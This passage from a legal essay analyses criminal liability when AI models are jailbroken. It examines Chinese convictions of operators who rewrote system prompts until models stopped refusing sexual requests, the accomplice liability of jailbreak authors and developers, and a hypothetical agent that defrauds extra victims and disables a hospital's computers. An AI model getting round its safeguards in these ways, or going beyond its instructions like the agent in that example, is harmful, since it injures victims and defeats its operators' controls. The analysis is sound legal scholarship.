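Suppose the user jailbreaks an agent and tells it to defraud the pensioner. The agent also defrauds the pensioner's neighbours and, while looking for account details, disables a hospital's computers. Krook would hold the user responsible for a larger crime of the same kind, which includes defrauding the neighbours. He would not hold the user responsible for an unrelated crime that the user neither intended nor foresaw, and disabling the hospital's computers is probably such a crime.

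That result is sensible, but the reasoning needs correcting for England. Krook relies on a 1985 decision, *Chan Wing-siu*, under which a person who foresaw that a companion might commit a further crime could be liable for it. In *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that this was wrong, and that foresight is only evidence of intent.

Hallevy separately proposes that, for unplanned crimes, the person behind the system should be liable in negligence if the further crime was a natural and probable consequence of the planned one. Kızılırmak thinks this adds little to existing rules. International tribunals have had a comparable doctrine, under which members of a criminal group are responsible for foreseeable crimes outside the group's plan. Coco doubts this doctrine can apply to AI, because it requires somebody to have committed the extra crime, and a machine cannot commit a crime.

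It seems simpler to ask what the user intended. A user who tells the agent to get as much money as it can from anyone intends to defraud whomever it picks. A user who named one pensioner did not intend the neighbours' loss, unless the user saw that it might well happen and accepted it, which would be conditional intent in Germany. For the hospital's losses, the user will usually be negligent at most.

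A jailbreak can matter here, because a user who deliberately removed the restrictions keeping an agent away from other targets will find it harder to claim surprise at what it did next. The prosecution would still have to show that this user saw the danger and accepted it.

The user's position also changes once they notice the harm. Coco would hold a person liable as a perpetrator if they see that a system is causing unlawful harm, have a legal duty to stop it, and deliberately let it continue. Kızılırmak gives the example of a driver in a partly automated car who sees that it is about to hit a pedestrian, recognises the pedestrian as an old enemy, and chooses not to brake. In Germany, the user who started the agent would probably have such a duty because they created the danger.

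With pictures, this second chance comes almost at once. Suppose another colleague was standing in the background of the photograph and the finished image sexualises her too. The user may not have intended that when making the request, but anyone who looks at the image and then sends it round the office has knowingly distributed a picture of both women.

### Copying a published jailbreak

A user who pastes in a stranger's jailbreak needs almost no effort or skill. This hardly affects the user's control over the picture, which comes from making the request and deciding what to do with the result. As with the defective drug, it does not matter that the user does not know why the pasted text works.

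Intent may be slightly harder to prove against a user who copies a jailbreak than against one who writes it. Someone who spent thirty hours on trial and error has few innocent explanations, but someone who copied a prompt from a forum might have believed it only made the chatbot less stiff. In most cases the user's next request will show their intent. A person who pastes in the prompt and then asks for a sexual picture of a named colleague has shown the same purpose as a person who wrote the prompt.

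The difference in effort is more likely to affect the sentence. Section 46 of the German Criminal Code requires judges to consider, among other things, the strength of will that an offender put into the crime. A judge could treat thirty hours of persistence as more aggravating than quickly copying a jailbreak, even though both users are perpetrators.

### The author who never uses the jailbreak

Someone who writes and publishes a jailbreak can at most be an accomplice to the crimes strangers commit with it, because the author does not control those crimes. The author does not know who will use the jailbreak, when, or for what, and cannot call the crime off. The exception that the Federal Court made for the leaders of East Germany does not apply, because readers of a forum are not part of a chain of command.

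Under Coco's account of accomplice liability in international law, an instigator must have influenced the perpetrator's decision. Publishing a method therefore does not instigate someone who had already decided and was only looking for a way, which probably describes most people who search for jailbreaks. Assistance fits better. A helper's contribution must be substantial, but it can be made long before the crime, from far away, and without any agreement with the perpetrator. A working jailbreak could well qualify as assistance if the user would otherwise have failed.

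The main obstacle to treating a jailbreak's author as an accomplice is the author's state of mind. International tribunals have often accepted that knowing one is assisting a crime is enough, while the ICC's treaty requires acting for the purpose of facilitating it. German law requires an accomplice to know the essential features of the offence, though not necessarily who the offender or victim is. Someone who posts a general method on an open forum knows that some readers may misuse it, but that knowledge seems too vague to suffice. An author who sends the method to a group of fraudsters, with advice on writing bank scripts, knows much more about the crime being assisted.

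Panattoni's discussion of websites built for crime supports the same conclusion. Where no law makes it an offence to run a site designed for creating fake nude images of real people, she suggests that its operators might still be accomplices in their users' crimes, because they designed and offered the service for that purpose. A jailbreak written and advertised for producing such images would be a close parallel.

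A person who supplies a jailbreak may be liable even if nobody uses it. Krook says that at common law a helper is liable only if the crime goes ahead, though a person who encourages it may be liable even if it does not. In England, the Serious Crime Act 2007 goes further. A person can be guilty of encouraging or assisting an offence that never takes place if they intend to encourage or assist it, or if they believe that it will happen and that their act will help.

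The same statute has a defence for people who acted reasonably, which could protect a researcher who publishes a weakness after a company has ignored private warnings. Someone selling a tool that makes fake nude images of colleagues would find that defence much harder to use.

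## When does the company behind a service count as the maker of the output?

A user who asks for an illegal picture and gets it has made the picture, but the company may have made it too. Two Chinese courts have convicted people who ran AI services of producing the obscene material their customers asked for. In both cases, the operators had jailbroken the model themselves before they had any customers.

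Both convictions rest on article 363 of China's criminal code, which punishes anyone who produces, copies, publishes, sells or disseminates obscene material for profit. Ordinary pornography can qualify, even if it doesn't show a child or a real person. A separate article covers people who disseminate obscene material without seeking a profit. Someone who produces it for private use and shows it to nobody generally commits neither offence, which matters for what happened to the customers.

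### The Yuyao picture service

The fullest account of the more recent case is *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报). Zheng, a former AI programmer at a large games company, came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build something similar. A colleague and some people Zheng had met online joined, making a team of six.

They started from an existing model and rewrote its system prompt until it stopped refusing sexual requests. They then added "character cards", which gave the model roles to play, and a picture generator. The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025. Customers paid, picked a character, exchanged pornographic messages with it and spent points on pictures. Police opened an investigation in July 2025 and had arrested all six by September.

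By then the service had generated more than 370,000 still pictures and 6,000 animated ones, and had taken in $24,000, or about six cents a picture. Examiners checked all the animated pictures and a random sample of 12,500 stills. They classed more than 5,000 of the animated pictures and more than 9,000 of the sampled stills as obscene. If the sample was representative, the service had produced over a quarter of a million obscene stills.

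The People's Court of Yuyao, a city in Zhejiang province, fined the six and sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Nobody appealed. The sentences are fairly light for the numbers involved. Under a 2004 interpretation by China's highest court and its chief prosecutors, making 5,000 obscene pictures for profit would ordinarily mean at least ten years. The Yuyao court instead placed the offence in the next category down, which carries three to ten years.

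Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, told Legal Daily that courts should limit the weight they give to the number of pictures, because AI can produce them in bulk with one click. Zhu also wanted courts to distinguish mass generation from generation on request, and public distribution from private exchanges with one customer.

### What "substantive control" means

The defendants correctly argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions, without which no picture would have existed. The court answered that the users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built. The defendants therefore had substantive control over what the model produced, and their conduct was a direct cause of the output.

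Zhu told Legal Daily that, in criminal law, "producing" obscene material means conceiving, designing and arranging it to express certain ideas or feelings. In the past, people usually did this by drawing, writing or editing. Zhu thought the law should adapt to AI. Zhu's argument rested mainly on what the defendants had done to the model. A general-purpose model comes with filters and is not a criminal tool, but the defendants kept testing its limits until they broke through them, which turned it into a tool dedicated to obscene output.

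This resembles Roxin's idea of control over the act, but applied to a whole business rather than a single picture. Each customer decided whether a particular picture would exist, but the defendants decided that the service would make pictures of that kind at all, and they could have stopped every one of them by shutting it down. A German judge looking for the central figure in the making of one picture might well choose the customer. The Yuyao court, however, was judging a business with about 376,000 pictures, which no customer controlled.

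The case for treating the company as the maker is stronger when its framework decides more of the output. A vending machine customer presses the button but can only get what the owner has stocked. Someone who rents a typewriter is also limited to its keys, yet nobody would say the rental shop wrote the letter. The Yuyao service was closer to the vending machine. According to a China News Service report, *大厂程序员利用AI模型制作淫秽物品牟利 被处有期徒刑* (张, 2026), customers who had chosen a character could spend points on pictures of differing explicitness. The day before the report appeared, the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes, which confirmed that existing criminal law covers obscene material made with AI.

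A Beijing Youth Daily commentary, republished by 千龙网 as *“越狱”AI大模型造黄，研发人员获刑冤不冤？* (2026), calls the users' role the defendants' best argument, then simply adopts the court's answer. It does not consider the harder case of a service that leaves its users much freer.

### Alien Chat

Alien Chat was such a service, or at least closer to one. It was a companion app from Shanghai that produced text rather than pictures, and its developers marketed it to young people as a source of closeness and emotional support. In *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, Zhang (2026) describes how two developers created it in May 2023 and connected it to foreign language models without the security assessment and registration that China requires. They attracted users with popularity rankings and a reward scheme. Police arrested them in April 2024 after users complained.

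The app then had 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 paying members. It had collected more than 3.63 million yuan (about 520,000 dollars) in membership fees, according to Cao (2026), *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*. That is more than twenty times the revenue of the Yuyao service.

To find out what people were using the service for, investigators picked 150 paying users at random and examined 12,495 segments of their chats. They classed 3,618 segments (29%) as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had received obscene text. The sample did not include the four-fifths of registered users who never paid.

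In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Zhang reports that the judges found proof of intent in the system prompts, which contained phrases such as "explicit sexual content is allowed". The developers reviewed only the characters' background stories and made no real check of what users typed or what the model wrote back.

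The court also relied on China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, administrative rules that give a provider a producer's responsibility for generated content. The defence objected that the app was already running when the rules came out. The judges replied that the developers, as industry insiders, knew about the rules and still did not comply.

The argument from the interim measures seems weaker than the argument from the prompts. The measures make companies responsible for content so that a regulator can order them to fix problems. If that responsibility also determined who "produced" something in criminal law, every provider would be the producer of everything its model generated, even output it had tried hard to prevent. The argument from the prompts relies instead on something these two developers did.

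### What the base model would have written anyway

The developers had not trained the model, and their defence emphasised this. In South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, Zhou Xiaoyang, the lawyer for one of them, argued that the foreign models available at the time were prone to giving pornographic answers, and said that technical experts had testified to this. According to Zhou, the client had edited the prompt only to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and user testimony showed that people had actively steered their chats towards sex.

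The court treated the developers as makers of pornography, although the arguments above, if right, make them look more like resellers of somebody else's poorly guarded product. According to Cao, the court concluded that the model would not have continuously generated obscene content without the repeated changes to the system prompt.

The word "continuously" matters because the base model may well have written something obscene now and then when a user pushed it. But few people would pay for a membership to get obscene output only occasionally, and the court could hold the developers responsible for making it reliable.

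Zhou asked the court for experiments to test whether identical prompts would necessarily produce pornographic content. That test is too strict, because a cause does not have to produce its effect every time. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. A better experiment would have sent the sampled users' messages to the same base model twice, with the developers' system prompt and without it. If 29% of the replies had been obscene with the prompt and 27% without it, the defence would have had a very strong argument. If only 2% had been obscene without it, the developers would have caused nearly all of the obscene content.

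No press report on the case describes a comparison like this, and it may have been impossible by 2026 if the foreign companies had withdrawn the models that the app used in 2023. The finding about causation is therefore the hardest part of the judgment to assess from outside.

The finding about intent is easier to accept. By Zhou's own account, the prompt said that explicit sexual content "is expected", which seems an unlikely instruction if the aim was livelier conversation. But this is evidence only of what the developers wanted. A prompt written in the hope of getting pornography may add nothing to what the model would have produced without it.

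The defence's argument also applies to users who jailbreak. A jailbreak makes a difference only if the safeguards would otherwise have blocked the output. The weaker the safeguards were, the more the output can be attributed to whoever left them weak rather than to the user.

### The appeal

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court first heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned the same day to consider whether authoritative experts should explain the technology before the lawyers argued about the law. A second hearing followed on 21 May.

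On 3 December 2026 the court convicted both developers of producing *and disseminating* obscene material for profit, and left their sentences at four years and eighteen months. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026), in the Beijing News, attributes this to a defendant's family, and *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (扬子晚报, 2026), in the Yangtse Evening Post, attributes it to Zhou. Neither report gives the court's reasons or the outcome of the request for experts and experiments.

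The unchanged prison sentences are not surprising, because Article 363 lists producing and disseminating as alternative ways of committing one offence, with the same penalties. Convicting someone of both need not lengthen the sentence.

The authorities had disagreed about the right charge from the start. The Beijing News reports that, for one of the two, police opened the case as illegal use of an information network, then detained the developer on suspicion of producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating obscene material and for the network offence, but took only the disseminating charge to trial. The district court rejected that charge and convicted the developer of producing.

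These changes reflect the difficulty of classifying a chatbot's replies. Calling a company a disseminator suggests that it passes on something that already exists, as a website does with uploaded videos, while calling it a producer means that the material originates with it. A chatbot's reply does not exist until the user writes, and it then goes to that user alone. According to Zhang, the district court had accepted that the chats lacked the characteristics of dissemination but insisted that the harm to society was serious. The appeal court evidently disagreed about dissemination. Perhaps it thought that sending obscene text to thousands of paying strangers is enough, even if each of them reads only their own chats.

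The appeal court left in place the district court's conclusion about who made the output. Courts in Yuyao and at both levels in Shanghai have now treated an operator who removes a model's safeguards to sell its output as the producer of that output.

### The users whom nobody charged

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objects to the Alien Chat verdict. According to the South China Morning Post, Yan thinks the developers supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography. Yan questions punishing the helpers when nobody has charged the users.

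This objection is serious because if the users were the real makers of the text and did nothing criminal, there was no crime for the developers to assist. Treating the developers as indirect perpetrators would not work well either, because nobody had deceived or coerced the users, who got roughly what they wanted. The convictions therefore depend on the developers being producers themselves.

The best reply is that the users went free because of how the offence is defined. Article 363 requires a purpose of profit, which someone chatting at home does not have, so the fact that they went unpunished does not show that the developers had the smaller part in making the text. Similarly, if a publisher commissioned an obscene novel for a single paying reader, the reader could ask for every scene without committing an offence, and nobody would conclude that the publisher was only a helper.

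Other Chinese lawyers defend the verdict by pointing to the scale of the business. Zhu Wei, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Cao that sexual talk in private chats stops being private once an uncontrolled, profit-driven platform amplifies it. Xu Hao, a lawyer in Beijing, said that although the chats may look private, the platform is public and minors may be using it.

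These are good reasons to regulate such an app, and perhaps to punish the people who run it, but not to call those people the makers of the text. A platform that only hosted users' own erotic stories would amplify those stories just as much. Zhou argued that the authorities should have started with a warning or an order to correct the problem. That seems fair for a new kind of business, but less so for one whose system prompt invited the content.

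People who use AI tools to make obscene material face prosecution in China if they sell it. A court in Hubei province sentenced a man to ten months in prison for selling erotic stories he wrote with AI. In April 2026 the Ministry of Public Security announced that police in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, had detained eight suspects over AI-made pornography, after a comics fan reported accounts offering "customized services" in an online group (Cao, 2026, *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*).

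Yan's objection would be much weaker in the example of the colleague's picture, because making that image is itself a crime. The user would be guilty, and the question would be whether the operator was too.

### When the user is the one who breaks the safeguards

Neither court had to decide what happens when a company builds safeguards and a user bypasses them. The analysis below is an inference from their reasoning, and a Chinese court could see it differently.

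Most of the reasoning is against treating the company as the maker. In Yuyao, the defendants became producers by probing the model's limits, breaking them and so turning a general tool into one for obscene output. When a user jailbreaks a hosted image service to get the colleague's picture, the user is the one who probes and breaks the limits. The Alien Chat test gives the same result. The court found that the obscene output would not have continued without the changes to the system prompt, and a service with working safeguards would likewise not have made the picture without the user's jailbreak.

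The Yuyao court's remark about the framework creates a difficulty, because every user of a hosted model works inside a framework that someone else built and can switch off. If building the framework were enough for substantive control, even a company with excellent safeguards would count as the maker of every picture that anyone extracted from its model.

The court probably did not mean this, since it would then have had no need to discuss at length how the defendants broke the model's restrictions. It also reasoned that users had stayed within the limits the defendants set, choosing among characters and picture types that the defendants wanted to sell. A user who jailbreaks a model goes outside the company's limits to get something the company tried to exclude.

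In each case, the company that trained the base model was in this position. To that company, the operators were customers who had jailbroken its product. The press reports mention no charges against it in either case. This is only weak evidence that it would have been innocent, because the Alien Chat models came from abroad, where Chinese prosecutors could hardly have reached their developers. But the Yuyao judge's view that a model with working filters is not a criminal tool also suggests that it would have been innocent.

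Chinese copyright cases lend some support, although they are civil cases, in which carelessness can be enough for liability. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a dispute in Hangzhou over a platform where users created and shared add-on models that generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court held that the platform had not directly created the infringing pictures but was liable as a contributor because it had not taken reasonable care. In a Shanghai case from November 2025, the user was the direct infringer and the platform was not liable, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). That platform had a complaints procedure and copyright clauses in its user agreement, and the court found no evidence of fault. Neither platform had jailbroken a model, and neither court called the platform the maker.

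The inference is less secure for companies that neither break their safeguards nor maintain them. Suppose the picture service learns that a published jailbreak works on it, sees subscriptions rise as word spreads, and does nothing for six months. It has not turned its model into a tool for sexual pictures of real people. But the Alien Chat court also counted the developers' failure to review chats against them, and cited the rule on producer responsibility. A court that gave those two points more weight could call the idle company a producer. The appeal court also added "disseminating", which might make a conviction easier still, since any hosted service sends its output to the user, whoever broke the safeguards. A conviction would still require proof of the intent specified by the offence, and the company's knowledge of the published jailbreak would be the obvious evidence.

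A company that does nothing about a weakness in its model seems to be letting others make the forbidden pictures, which is different from writing the prompt that tells the model to produce them. If the company is guilty of anything, it is probably guilty as a helper.

A company could also be the maker without breaking any safeguards, because it never installed them. Suppose Zheng's team had trained its own model on pornography and never taught it to refuse. There would have been nothing to jailbreak, but the team would have had at least as much control over the output, so it would be strange if its legal position were better. Breaking the safeguards in Yuyao and Shanghai is best understood as strong evidence that the operators had steered the model towards illegal output. Training data, advertising or a paid feature can provide the same evidence.

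A user who downloads a model and retrains it until it no longer refuses is in much the same position as Zheng. The user removes the safeguards, runs the model and asks for the picture, all outside any framework set by the developer. On the Yuyao court's reasoning, the user has substantive control over the output, and the developer has none unless it built the model for that purpose.

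## When is the developer of a jailbroken model an accomplice?

A company that did not make an illegal picture may still be guilty of helping the user to make it. Section 27 of Germany's criminal code covers helpers. According to Hefendehl's University of Freiburg lecture notes, *Teilnahme (Teil 2)*, it requires that somebody intentionally committed an unlawful act, that the helper assisted it, and that the helper intended both the assistance and the offence. The last requirement is known as double intent.

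Heinrich (2025), a law professor in Tübingen, explains that someone can be an accomplice even if the main offender is not culpable. If the user who makes the colleague's picture is legally insane, the court must acquit the user but could still convict somebody at the company.

Assistance is usually easy to establish. The operator's machines generate the picture, and the developer's model makes that possible. Under German law, a contribution counts as assistance if it made the crime easier, so even the fraudster who could have written the bank script by hand was assisted.

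Intent is the difficult part, but conditional intent is enough. A manager who sees that users may well make illegal pictures, and accepts this, seems to meet that definition.

### Ordinary goods and services

Read literally, that definition would make many shopkeepers criminals. A hardware seller, for example, may suspect that a customer wants a screwdriver for a burglary and sell it anyway. German lawyers call such everyday conduct a neutral act and have long argued about when it becomes criminal assistance.

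The Federal Court of Justice looks mainly at what the helper knew. In a 2000 judgment on bank employees who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously, it held that an everyday service becomes assistance if the customer's only aim is to commit a crime and the helper knows it. A helper who merely thinks a crime is possible is normally not guilty, unless the risk they recognised was so high that, by helping, they in effect took up the cause of someone obviously inclined to offend.

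Critics think this makes guilt depend too heavily on the helper's thoughts. *Strafbarkeitsrisiken für Softwareproduzenten*, a German article about the programming of file-sharing software, argues for an objective test based on the statutory rules for online services, which would reduce software makers' risk of criminal liability. Such a test would be more predictable, but those rules mostly concern companies that store or transmit other people's material, so they fit a model that generates new material less well.

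Under the Federal Court's test, a general-purpose chatbot looks like an ordinary service. An operator who knows only that some of its millions of users will jailbreak the chatbot is in roughly the ironmonger's position. The operator is in a much worse position if its monitoring has flagged an account used only to make sexual pictures of real people and a manager keeps it open for the revenue.

### The Passau study

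The most detailed German analysis of AI providers as helpers in a user's crime is the January 2026 study by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. Two computer scientists wrote a scenario in which a user deliberately generates realistic sexual images of children. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed it separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The offence requires intent, so carelessness alone could not make anyone guilty.

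In the baseline scenario, a developer publishes a general-purpose image model for download. The developer trained it with state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of such images, but the terms of use do not mention them. After release, the developer cannot see what users do or intervene. The lawyers concluded that the user is the perpetrator and that the individual legally responsible for the model may be a helper, depending on intent. They then varied features of the model and the service to see what would make intent easier or harder to prove.

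The lawyers' assessment depended heavily on moderation, meaning the measures that prevent a model from generating illegal material. They thought assistance unlikely if state-of-the-art measures reduce the risk to a level that criminal law still tolerates. Missing or outdated measures may show that the person responsible consciously accepted the risk. On this view, the company whose service held out for thirty hours would probably not be an accomplice. If a single reworded request was enough, the prosecution would have a first piece of evidence against the company, though one lapse proves little about a whole system.

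The lawyers would judge these measures at the moment when the user gains access to the model. For a hosted model, each request counts as new access, so protection that was adequate in January may be inadequate in June if a jailbreak published in February still works. For a downloadable model, the relevant date is the day the user downloads it, not the day the developer published it. A model downloaded after three unchanged years in a research archive would have to meet the standards at the time of the download.

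The usual rule is that intent must exist when a person acts, and a researcher who uploads a well-protected model in 2026 acts in 2026. To blame the researcher for a download in 2029, a prosecutor would have to treat leaving the file online as continuing conduct or as a culpable failure to remove it. Once other people have copied the file to their own sites, the researcher can no longer take it out of circulation.

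Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosting a model over publishing its weights, because a host keeps control after release. But a host also learns more about misuse, which can trigger legal duties to act and help prove intent. A company could try to avoid this knowledge by publishing the weights and ignoring how they are used. The researchers partly address this problem by arguing that such a company may still know about the misuse from outside reports or its own expertise.

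If a third party has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the user. Under that reasoning, liability in the Yuyao case would fall mainly on Zheng's team rather than the company that trained the base model. The developer would also be less exposed to liability when a user downloads a model and retrains it alone. But the researchers warn that a developer may still be liable for misuse of a version that somebody else altered.

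Terms of use do not protect the provider either. The lawyers thought a clause forbidding illegal images could even count against the provider, as evidence that it foresaw the risk and accepted it.

Several other features also matter:

- **Purpose.** Advertising a model for nudity makes intent easier to prove, and offering one specifically for abuse images makes it clear.
- **Storage.** A provider that stores users' images is not liable for storing illegal ones until it actually knows of them, but must then remove or block them without delay.
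- **Sharing and selling.** A provider that knowingly sells user histories containing illegal images could be a perpetrator of distribution. One that knowingly lets users share such images may be a helper.
- **Location.** Servers abroad offer no safety, since German prosecutors can pursue this offence worldwide.

The researchers knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, and accept that other German lawyers may disagree. As a warning, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers had used the service to reach child abuse images. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

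### Does knowing about jailbreaks mean accepting them?

The Passau analysis has the strange consequence that a conscientious developer's precautions help a prosecutor prove that it knew what could happen. These precautions include paying experts to attack its model, reading the research on jailbreaks, banning illegal uses in its terms, and carrying out the risk assessments that European law may require. A developer that took none of them would leave less evidence of what it knew.

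But conditional intent requires accepting the risk as well as knowing about it. In German law, somebody who sees a danger but seriously trusts that the harm will not happen is only negligent, and negligence is not enough to make them liable as a helper. A conscientious developer can therefore argue that its safeguards show it did not accept the risk, since a company that spends heavily on stopping illegal pictures is unlikely to have accepted them.

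This reply works well for any particular user but less well for millions of them. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in every system it tested, so an informed developer cannot seriously trust that nobody will ever succeed. It releases the model anyway, as a car manufacturer sells cars knowing that some buyers will drive drunk and kill people. If selling a product with that knowledge counted as accepting the harm, car manufacturers would be accomplices to those drivers' crimes.

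A better explanation for the careful developer's innocence is that the law tolerates some risk from useful products. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues rely on this when they ask whether safeguards have reduced the risk to a tolerable level. The Federal Court's rule on neutral acts has a similar effect, because knowing that some customer may commit a crime is not enough to make someone an accomplice. On this explanation, safeguards matter because they reduce the risk, and the court need not decide what an executive privately hoped.

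A company that never tested its model will struggle to show that the remaining risk was tolerable, so it has less reason to stay ignorant. Ignorance could still help in a criminal trial, though, because German courts can treat indifference to a danger as acceptance only if the defendant recognised the danger. A manager who never thought about jailbreaks may have been grossly careless without being an accomplice. With jailbreaks so widely known, few managers at AI companies could plausibly claim this.

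The argument about terms of use seems weak. In *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*, a University of Passau article about the study, co-author Svenja Wölfel repeats that a ban on illegal use may show the developer's awareness of the risk. That is true, but the dispute will usually be about whether the developer accepted the risk, not whether it knew of it. Such bans are so common that they can hardly distinguish companies that accept the risk from those that do not. It would also be perverse if a company improved its position by deleting the ban. Closing the accounts of users who break the rules is much better evidence of a company's attitude than the ban itself.

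Acceptance is easier to infer when a company keeps offering a feature after learning that people are misusing it on a large scale. The same article describes users flooding the platform X with revealing pictures that the chatbot Grok had made from photographs of real people, some of them minors. Steffen Herbold, who led the research team, questioned whether limiting access to paying users was enough, given how easily users could get round Grok's safeguards.

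### Failing to prevent an offence

Under section 13 of the German Criminal Code, a person who fails to prevent a harm can be as guilty as someone who causes it, but only if they had a legal duty to make sure it did not happen. A passer-by who ignores a burglary has no such duty.

Prosecutors would often not need this rule against the operator of a hosted model, because the operator acts whenever its machines generate a picture. They are more likely to need it against a developer that published a model in good faith and later learned of a serious weakness, or against a manager who inherits a badly protected service and leaves it unchanged.

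A duty to prevent harm can arise from responsibility for a source of danger or from having wrongfully created one, but German courts are reluctant to make one adult answer for another's crimes. In 1982 the Federal Court held that people do not generally have to prevent others from committing crimes in their homes. It made an exception for a home whose character or location makes it a source of danger, which the occupier must then secure. That exception might cover an image service that readily undresses people in photographs, but probably not an ordinary chatbot with working filters.

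Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found no explicit duty in German law to prevent a model from generating child abuse images. They infer the need for safeguards from the possibility that omitting them might show intent, and suggest that legislators could make the duty explicit. They add that deciding against countermeasures because of the cost could be evidence of active conduct rather than a failure to act. That may stretch the evidence, since deciding not to act is still an omission, but a memo recording the decision would be damaging evidence that the developer accepted the risk.

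### The English arms supplier

English law looks stricter about intent because, since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v Jogee* (2016), it has treated foresight only as evidence of intent. Ameen Jogee had encouraged a friend who then stabbed a man to death. The trial judge told the jury it could convict Jogee of murder if he had realised his friend might use the knife to cause serious injury. The Supreme Court held that the jury had to decide whether Jogee had intended to assist or encourage the crime.

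The judges did not require the accomplice to want the crime to happen. They gave the example of someone who supplies a weapon to a person with no lawful use for it, and who intends to provide the means for a crime but does not care whether it takes place. The supplier need not know which crime the other person has in mind, as long as it falls within the range of crimes that the supplier meant to assist. The prosecution also need not prove that the help made any difference to the outcome.

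Someone who strips the safeguards from a model and sells it to a gang of fraudsters is much like this arms supplier, whether the gang uses it for bank scripts or fake invoices. But the developer of a general chatbot shows no intention to help a criminal by supplying it, because nearly all of its customers have lawful uses for it.

The judges also described intent as "conditional", but unlike German lawyers they meant a plan to do something if the occasion arises, such as robbers agreeing to shoot if anyone resists. Seeing a risk and accepting it may be enough in Germany, but in England it is only evidence from which a jury may infer intent. The result might well be the same in both countries for a manager who knows that one account is producing illegal pictures and deliberately keeps serving it.

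Section 44 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 applies to people who intend to assist a crime, and it expressly provides that foreseeing the assistance is not enough to show that intention. Section 45 requires only a belief that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it. A developer who is certain that somebody will jailbreak its image model might meet that test, though it is doubtful whether a belief about unknown crimes by unknown users would be specific enough. Even if it were, the developer could raise the Act's defence of acting reasonably, and its safeguards would be its best evidence.

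### American judges and indifferent suppliers

American courts have discussed suppliers mostly in civil cases that draw on the criminal law of aiding and abetting. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2023, relatives of a man killed in an attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They argued that the companies had assisted the terrorist group ISIS by letting its supporters use their platforms and by recommending its videos to other users, and that the companies had known about this for years.

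The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another person's wrongdoing. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and their recommendation systems had matched its videos to interested viewers as they did all other content. That left only their failure to remove the group, and American law generally does not punish people for failing to act unless they have an independent duty to do so. The relatives had identified no such duty, and the justices thought that even breaching one would not have turned distant inaction into knowing and substantial help with the attack.

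This is encouraging for AI companies, but the comparison is imperfect. The justices stressed that the platforms transmitted most content without inspecting it, whereas a hosted model writes the bank script itself, and its filters may have examined both the request and the answer. The justices also held that courts can infer culpable help more easily when the link between the defendant's act and the wrong is direct, and that link is very direct when a company's machines make the colleague's picture.

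They left room for other exceptions too. A supplier might be liable for providing a routine service in an unusual way, or for selling a terrorist group goods so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. They pointed to a 1943 case in which a drug company kept mailing a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could need. An AI company that gave a known fraudster unusually high usage limits and switched off its filters would face a similar risk of liability.

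In 2025 the same court rejected a lawsuit in which Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of helping rogue dealers supply drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that manufacturers do not become accomplices of independent shops merely by failing to stop them from breaking the law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). The justices had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had accused the whole industry of helping unidentified dealers without pointing to particular sales, so it needed evidence of pervasive and culpable assistance. A developer who knows from statistics that some users will succeed in jailbreaking its model resembles these manufacturers.

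In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court went further, though only for copyright. Over about two years, Cox, an internet provider with some six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that people were using its connections to share music illegally. The record companies complained that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for this, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies a billion dollars.

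The court reversed the judgment against Cox. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. To prove intent, a copyright owner must show that the provider either encouraged the infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that the ruling will make it harder to hold companies, including AI companies, liable for their users' infringements.

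Under that test, the developer of a general image generator is not liable unless it promotes the forbidden use. The developer of a service built only to undress people in photographs would be liable if the same rule applied to such pictures. Missing filters can still count as some evidence. In an earlier case, the court held the file-sharing company Grokster's lack of filters against it because there was also evidence that it had courted infringers. The lack of filters alone would not have been enough.

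Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have asked whether Cox meant to assist particular acts of infringement. She thought it did not, because a notice identified only an internet connection, which a whole household or university might share.

The operator of a hosted model often knows much more than Cox did. It may have the user's account and payment details and the exact words of each request. If its staff read the requests for sexual pictures of the colleague and left the account open, Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox would not excuse them.

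## Does the user's deliberate act break the chain of causation?

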